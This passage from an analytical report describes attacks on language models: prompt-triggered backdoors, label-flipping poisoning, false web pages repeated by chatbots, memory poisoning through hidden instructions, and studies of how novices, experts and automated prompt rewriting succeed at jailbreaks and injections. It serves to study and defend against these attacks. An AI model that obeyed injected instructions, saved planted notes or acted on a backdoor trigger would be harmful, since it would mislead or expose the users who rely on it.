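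The researchers found that training only a small adapter, instead of all the model's parameters, made ProAttack much less successful. Adapter training doesn't protect against backdoors in general, because the AISLE researcher used adapters to plant his backdoors in open-weight models. Unlike ProAttack's attacker, who supplies only data, he also controlled the training.

ProAttack is a backdoor but not label flipping. Its trigger is a question in the prompt, but it isn't prompt injection either, because the question doesn't tell the model to give a wrong answer and wouldn't make an unpoisoned model give one. Rewording questions takes much less skill than FLIP, and a hobbyist could do it with a short script. However, the attacker needs more access than for FLIP, because he has to change the text of training examples.

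Shuai Zhao, the first author, told Help Net Security that attackers could tamper with the prompt templates people share online. A shared template alone wouldn't be enough, because if a developer used it for every example, the model wouldn't learn to link it with one answer. The attacker would have to supply a dataset in which the template appears only with examples that have that answer.

### A false page that a chatbot finds by searching

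In February 2026 the BBC journalist Thomas Germain published an article on his own website that ranked technology reporters by how well they ate hot dogs. He put himself first and based the ranking on a championship that doesn't exist. ChatGPT and Google's AI answers were repeating his claims within 24 hours, he says in the Scientific American interview *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. During the interview, the host searched for another of his inventions, traffic officers famous for hula-hooping, and Google's AI summary described them as real people.

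*Poisoning AI Training Data* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Germain, who says the article took 20 minutes to write and didn't fool the chatbot Claude. The title puts the experiment in the wrong category, because developers are very unlikely to have collected the page, trained new models on it and released them within a day. A simpler explanation, given in eWeek's *Google AI Search Manipulation Sparks New Spam Crackdown*, is that chatbots sometimes search the live web and build an answer from what they find.

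The article wasn't a prompt injection in the usual sense either, since it contained false claims but no instructions for a chatbot. NIST's broad wording about untrusted input combined with a trusted prompt could arguably cover it, but the defences are different. A chatbot that ignored all instructions on web pages would still repeat the ranking, because the page contained the information the user asked for. The chatbot would have to judge whether the source was reliable, for example by looking for independent confirmation.

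A layperson can do this because it takes only a website and an ordinary article. Feedback is also quick and free. Germain could ask the chatbots about hot dogs whenever he liked. When some of them suggested the article might be a joke, he added a line saying it wasn't satire, and for a while after that the chatbots seemed to take it more seriously.

He had also chosen an easy subject. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* points out that search data showed little or no search activity for the topic, so a single page could dominate it. When Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider published an article giving herself the title, the chatbot she was trying to fool still named Germain. He thinks this was mainly because other pages had repeated his claim by then, including his own BBC article explaining that it was false.

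Germain found companies influencing AI answers even about health and personal finance, although subjects that are worth money usually have more competition. He also mentions a study in which ChatGPT was asked for the best product of some kind. In about 44% of cases, it cited a company's own ranking that put the company first, though a citation doesn't prove that the ranking decided the answer. Such answers can mislead even careful readers. In *How Google and AI Nearly Made a Seasoned Reporter Spiral*, Elliott (2026) describes how a company's fictional website and Google's unreliable answers made him think he had missed something major in his reporting.

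Google now counts attempts to manipulate its AI search responses as spam. PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026) reports that the company made this change on May 15 to clarify existing rules rather than add new ones. In August, Full Fact (2026) still got misinformation from several chatbots when it asked about false claims circulating online, though the people who spread those claims may not have been trying to influence chatbots.

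If a developer later collects Germain's page and trains a model on it, the false claims become poisoned training data, and the page moves into another category even though its text hasn't changed.

### An instruction saved in an assistant's memory

Some assistants keep notes about their users, and the surrounding program adds these to the model's input in later conversations. If an instruction hidden in a web page or email gets the assistant to save a note, that note can keep affecting answers long after the page or email has left the model's context. This is often called memory poisoning. Its effects can last as long as those of data poisoning, but it involves no training and is a form of prompt injection.

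A saved note can also behave like a backdoor. Suppose it tells the assistant to recommend a certain bank whenever the owner asks about loans. The note has no visible effect until the subject comes up, much as a backdoor has none until the trigger appears. But the note is ordinary text, so the owner can find it in the list of saved memories and delete it, which nobody can do with a backdoor in the model's parameters.

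The note may outlast a backdoor if the owner never looks at it. A service that replaces its model gets rid of any backdoor in the old one, but it will probably carry its users' saved notes over to the new one. But a backdoored model can affect everyone who uses it, whereas a note normally affects one account, so the attacker has to reach each victim separately.

Planting a note requires the same access as any other indirect injection, and one sentence may be enough. However, the attack has an extra step, because the assistant has to save the instruction and then follow it later. Once the note is saved, the attacker gets a chance at that last step in each later conversation. Microsoft's findings on the summary buttons suggest that success depends on the assistant and can change over time.

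### Two questions that sort the cases

Two questions separate these attacks more clearly than their names do: whether the attack changes the model's weights (its trained parameters), and whether it works by instruction or by example. An instruction tells the model what to do. An example, as used here, is anything the model learns from or takes as information, including a false label or a false claim.

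| Attack | Changes the weights? | Works by |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary label flipping | Yes | Example |
| FLIP | Yes | Example |
| ProAttack | Yes | Example |
| False page found by a search | No | Example |
| Hidden instruction in an email | No | Instruction |
| Instruction saved in memory | No | Instruction |

An attacker who wants to change a model's weights has to get material into someone else's training run, or train the model himself and persuade people to use it. He may wait months for a result, but it can then affect every user. An attacker who leaves the weights alone only has to put text where the model will read it, and he can often test the text on his own account first.

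The difference between instruction and example matters most for defence. Developers can train a model to ignore instructions from untrusted sources and limit what it can do if it follows one. Neither measure helps against a false label or a false article. The developer or the model has to check those against other evidence.

During training, a model learns to predict a document's text rather than follow the instructions in it, so no attack in the table changes the weights by getting the model to obey an instruction. Hu and colleagues wrote poisoned prose that stated a rule for agents to follow, but even this worked as an example of text in which the rule was true.

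A prompt injection could still affect a model's weights indirectly. Suppose a company uses an agent to prepare its training data, and a stranger's hidden instruction makes the agent change some labels. The injection would give the stranger an insider's access, but the attack would succeed only if the false labels passed the company's checks and altered the next model.

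## How much skill matters: novices, experts, ready-made tools and AI help

A prompt injection that plants a note in someone's AI assistant may take only one sentence, though finding a sentence that works may take skill. FLIP, the backdoor attack that uses only wrong labels, requires someone who can train models. Experiments suggest that experts are better than novices at finding sentences that work, but that persistence and tools made by others can replace much of that expertise.

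### Novices and experts against GPT-3.5

In *Don't Listen To Me*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) asked 92 people to make GPT-3.5, a widely used model at the time, write a believable fake news story. The model normally refused such requests, so participants had to jailbreak it. They rated their own knowledge of jailbreaking from 1 to 10, and the researchers classed the 46 who gave themselves 5 or less as novices and the other 46 as experts. In each group, 23 people could use ChatGPT to help write their prompts and 23 could not. All participants had used ChatGPT before. They could try as often as they liked and stop whenever they wanted, and each received a $15 gift card.

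Human annotators scored every response from 0 for a refusal to 3 for a detailed answer. The experts' best attempts scored 2 or 3 more often, and experts tended to succeed more times. Some novices got only refusals. Yu and colleagues chart the four groups' scores but don't give a success rate for each group. They write in their summary that users often succeeded regardless of expertise. Many novices did succeed, but novices did not do as well as experts.

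In this experiment, novices and experts differed most in how they started, and expertise mostly helped people avoid wasting early attempts. Of the 46 novices, 39 entered the forbidden request unchanged, compared with 11 of the experts. This never worked, and neither did the small changes that 21 novices tried. Most experts imitated prompts already circulating online. The novices' ideas were more varied, and some novices found an approach that was new to the researchers, who had already sorted through 448 published prompts. Everyone who used it got at least one detailed answer.

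The labels "novice" and "expert" are rough, because participants rated themselves and few chose 8 or higher. The study therefore compares people who knew little about jailbreaking with people who knew something about it. Professionals might have done much better than either group.

### From jailbreaks to prompt injection

Jailbreaks and prompt injections both use ordinary language, so people can attempt either without knowing how to program. But the participants got immediate feedback, which someone who emails an injection to a stranger's assistant usually lacks. They also only had to make the model produce text. An injection meant to steal a file has to work with the agent's tools, and an attacker can't learn which tools a company has connected to its assistant by practising on a chatbot.

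GPT-3.5 was also an easier target than current models. In 2024, Yu and colleagues found GPT-4 significantly harder to jailbreak than GPT-3.5. In *CYBERSECEVAL 3*, Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2024) tried 251 prewritten prompt injections on several models, without revising any that failed, and reported success rates of roughly 20% to 40%. In the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena in late 2025, people who could revise their texts succeeded in 3.2% of attempts. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because some of the 2024 tests had easy goals, such as getting a chatbot to reveal a secret word, while the Arena usually required the agent to hide what it had done. Still, a stock phrase that might have worked on a 2024 model is probably a poor guide to what works now.

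### Skill and persistence in the Arena

The Arena's organisers measured how unevenly contestants contributed, though they didn't compare novices with experts. Dziemian and colleagues report that the top 50 of the 464 contestants accounted for about 88% of the attempts and about 88% of the successes. They conclude that a few skilled people had a disproportionate influence on the results. But the two shares are about the same, which suggests that effort mattered at least as much as skill. The averages below assume that the same 50 people led both counts.

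| | Top 50 contestants | Other 414 contestants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attempts per person | about 4,800 | about 80 |
| Successes per person | about 150 | about 2.5 |
| Successes per attempt | 3.2% | 3.2% |

There could be some difference in skill that these averages don't show. The 88% figures are approximate, so the top 50 may have done somewhat better per attempt than the table shows. They may also have spent more of their attempts on the hardest scenarios, which would lower their rate. People who succeed early also have more reason to continue, particularly when there is prize money.

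Knowing the common tricks doesn't seem to explain much of the success either. Dziemian and colleagues sorted the attempts into 27 strategies, 24 of which had success rates between 3.0% and 4.3%. Most attempts combined several strategies, which makes their effects hard to separate. But no strategy worked reliably, so contestants probably depended on getting the details right and testing many versions.

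A few contestants were unusually good at finding texts that work in many scenarios. The 63 nearly identical texts that succeeded in 21 scenarios and on nine models all came from one person. Three smaller families of texts each worked in at least five scenarios, and each family also came from a single person.

Anyone who can write can inject a weak model that they can test freely, but it is much less clear that they can inject a strong model that reads someone else's inbox. The 414 less active contestants succeeded about 1,000 times between them. But at the 0.5% success rate for Claude Opus 4.5, 80 attempts would give an average of only 0.4 successes. Even if every attempt had the same chance, about two thirds of people who made 80 attempts would fail every time. People who enter a hacking contest also probably know more than most.

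### Copying what others have found

Once somebody has found a text that works, using it takes hardly any skill. To see how well copying works, Yu and colleagues combined the 448 published jailbreak prompts with forbidden requests and sent a sample of the combinations to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and PaLM-2, a Google model. The models failed to refuse in 20% to 29% of responses, depending on the kind of prompt. Evasive answers counted as successes, so the share of useful answers was lower, but four of the prompts succeeded more than half the time on average across the three models.

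Researchers can limit this kind of copying by choosing what to publish. Dziemian and colleagues published 95 texts that had worked on an open-weight model but not on any closed one. They described the most widely effective texts only in outline. They gave each developer the attacks on its own models and shared the full collection with British and American government institutes.

Copied texts also stop working as developers train their models against known attacks. An expert can then look for a new text, but someone who only copied the old one may not know why it failed. Anyone who buys an attack tool has the same problem unless its maker keeps updating it.

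### Nightshade and Poison Fountain

Ready-made tools can also let people poison data without understanding the mathematics. According to TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini*, artists use a program called Nightshade to alter their images slightly before posting them. The images look almost the same to people but are harder for AI systems to learn from. Working out these changes without the program would take a practitioner. Artists also have the access they need because they are altering their own work.

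People who use Nightshade still depend on a developer to collect the altered images and train on them. Their images also share a weakness, because a method that recognises or removes Nightshade's changes could work on every image altered by the same version. An expert who designs an original change for each image avoids this weakness but has to do far more work.

Poison Fountain, which began in January 2026, offers a similar service to website owners. Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, writes that the project gives site owners links to hide in their pages. The links lead AI companies' crawlers to an almost endless supply of code with logic errors and other bugs. A site owner can add a link without knowing anything about machine learning. The organisers say they want to "inflict damage on machine intelligence systems", which they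 consider a threat to the human species. An anonymous source told The Register that the project's members work for major US AI companies.

Neither Landymore nor the Croatian news site 24sata (*‘Otrovat ćemo vam modele’*) reports any measured effect on a trained model. Landymore leaves open how many site owners will take part and whether AI companies can easily filter out the bad code.

24sata connects Poison Fountain with the finding that 250 documents can plant a backdoor, but the project is trying to damage models in general rather than plant a trigger. The researchers didn't test whether a small number of documents can do that. Anthropic explains that they chose a backdoor that produces gibberish partly because they could measure it straight after pretraining, whereas one that produces vulnerable code can be measured reliably only after fine-tuning.

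General damage probably takes much more poison than a backdoor with a rare trigger phrase, because buggy code competes with all the correct code in the training data. The harm should therefore depend on the share of bad code rather than a fixed number of documents, and a few thousand links might make no noticeable difference to a large dataset. Developers can also run some of the code to see whether it works, although this won't catch every subtle error.

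TechRadar suggests that specialised systems used by hospitals, banks and governments are more attractive targets than commercial chatbots, because they often have narrower training data and fewer checks. A smaller amount of poisoned data could do more harm there. But if a hospital trains its system on its own records, a volunteer with a personal website may have no way to reach them.

### A crowd with one false story

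Many people working together can sometimes replace an expert. A Reddit group devoted to poisoning AI systems gained 46,000 followers between January and August 2026, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026). Its members write false posts and hope that AI systems will repeat them. One of their favourite false claims was that US Vice President J.D. Vance had died of rabies.

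In June, the search engine DuckDuckGo's AI answers falsely stated that Vance had infected President Trump and that both had died. Dellinger (2026), in *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI, Mistakenly Claims Trump Died*, attributes the error partly to the Reddit campaign and partly to the AI system's mistakes in combining several sources. A layperson can join such a campaign by writing a post. Many posts together make a false story appear independently supported, which a single page like Thomas Germain's hot dog ranking can't do.

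The word "lobotomising" in AdNews's headline overstates this evidence. DuckDuckGo uses models trained by other companies to summarise search results, so an error in one of its summaries doesn't show that the posts changed any model's parameters. The number of followers is also a poor measure of how many people wrote posts, because people can follow the group just to read it.

### Help from chatbots and coding assistants

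An AI system might give novices the knowledge they lack, but early studies found little benefit. In the jailbreak experiment, Yu and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between people who could use ChatGPT's help and people who couldn't. They report a p-value of 0.116, although their test statistic would normally give about 0.15. Neither value shows that the help was useless. The measured difference was about 0.3 standard deviations, and a study of this size would miss a real effect that large more than half the time. The researchers also tested novices and experts together, so they could have missed a benefit to novices alone.

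How participants used ChatGPT mattered too. Nine asked it to write the whole attack, and it refused. Others asked for help with only part of the work, such as wording, and sometimes succeeded.

Automation had a much clearer effect. Yu and colleagues built a program in which one language model rewrote a failed prompt, another scored the target's response, and the process repeated up to 100 times. They gave it 766 failed attempts from the experiment, and it turned 729 of them into prompts that worked. The researchers had built their expertise into the program by telling it which kinds of changes to try, so a novice using such a program would need little expertise, at least against GPT-3.5.

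Wan and colleagues studied a different skill, breaking into computer systems. Their 62 volunteers all worked at Meta, which made the model in the test, and half were experts in offensive security. The others had technical backgrounds, so they were closer to hobbyists than to laypeople. Each person spent an hour on a hacking exercise with ordinary search engines, then another hour on a similar exercise with help from Llama 3 405B.

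With the model's help, the non-experts completed 22% more stages on average and saved about nine minutes per stage, while the experts completed 6% fewer stages. None of these differences was statistically significant, and no non-expert finished a whole exercise. The comparison may have favoured the model, because everyone used it second and could apply what they had learned in the first hour.

These results are from 2024, when chatbots mostly gave advice that people had to carry out themselves. Current coding assistants can write the code, run it and fix the errors. Neither study shows how much these assistants would help a hobbyist fine-tune a backdoored model. Security professionals have planted backdoors in open-weight models for less than $100, but they already knew how to prepare the examples and judge the result.

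A coding assistant would probably help most with installing the software, formatting the examples and getting the training program to run. An assistant might refuse if the user told it the purpose, but it wouldn't always know, because these are ordinary programming tasks and the same training program works for harmless and harmful examples. The hobbyist would still have to test whether the backdoor responded to the wrong phrases or made the model worse at everything else. Without that testing, they could easily publish a model that doesn't work or whose backdoor is easy to notice.

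The demonstrations by professionals suggest that a hobbyist with a coding assistant could now manage the simpler versions of this task, but they don't show how many hobbyists would succeed. An experiment could measure this directly by giving hobbyists the task with and without an assistant, on a model that nobody else uses, and counting how many produced a working backdoor that left the model's ordinary behaviour intact.

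### Law, traces and access

People who borrow a tool still face legal risk when they use it, since stealing data with a copied injection is still stealing data. The task in the jailbreak experiment was inspired by a 2023 arrest in which Chinese police accused a man of using ChatGPT to spread fake news. The accusation was about the news he spread, regardless of how he got the model to write it. Microsoft's lawsuit over false "not spam" reports also shows that the organiser of an attack can be sued even if the attack involves only pressing buttons.

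Experts may run less legal risk because they know how to test an attack safely. The Arena's contestants had the organisers' permission, and Adnan Khan tried his attack on a copy of the Cline project. A novice who finds an attack text on a forum and sends it to a real company's assistant has no such permission. The law is less clear for someone who publishes misleading text on their own website, and it may vary between countries. 24sata notes that deliberately sabotaging training data raises legal and ethical questions.

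Attackers also leave traces. An applicant who hides an instruction in a résumé has put their name at the top of it, and researchers who hid requests in their papers had put theirs on the first page. A false vote belongs to an account, an altered model has an uploader, and an attacker who asks for money by email has to say where to send it. Experts are more likely to know how to hide behind stolen or false identities, but this takes extra work that a ready-made attack tool may not do.

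Skill can sometimes create access. Whoever attacked Cline, for example, reached its publishing credentials through an agent that answered problem reports. More often, skill can't help if the victim's assistant lacks the tool the attack needs or if the attacker can't edit the label file.
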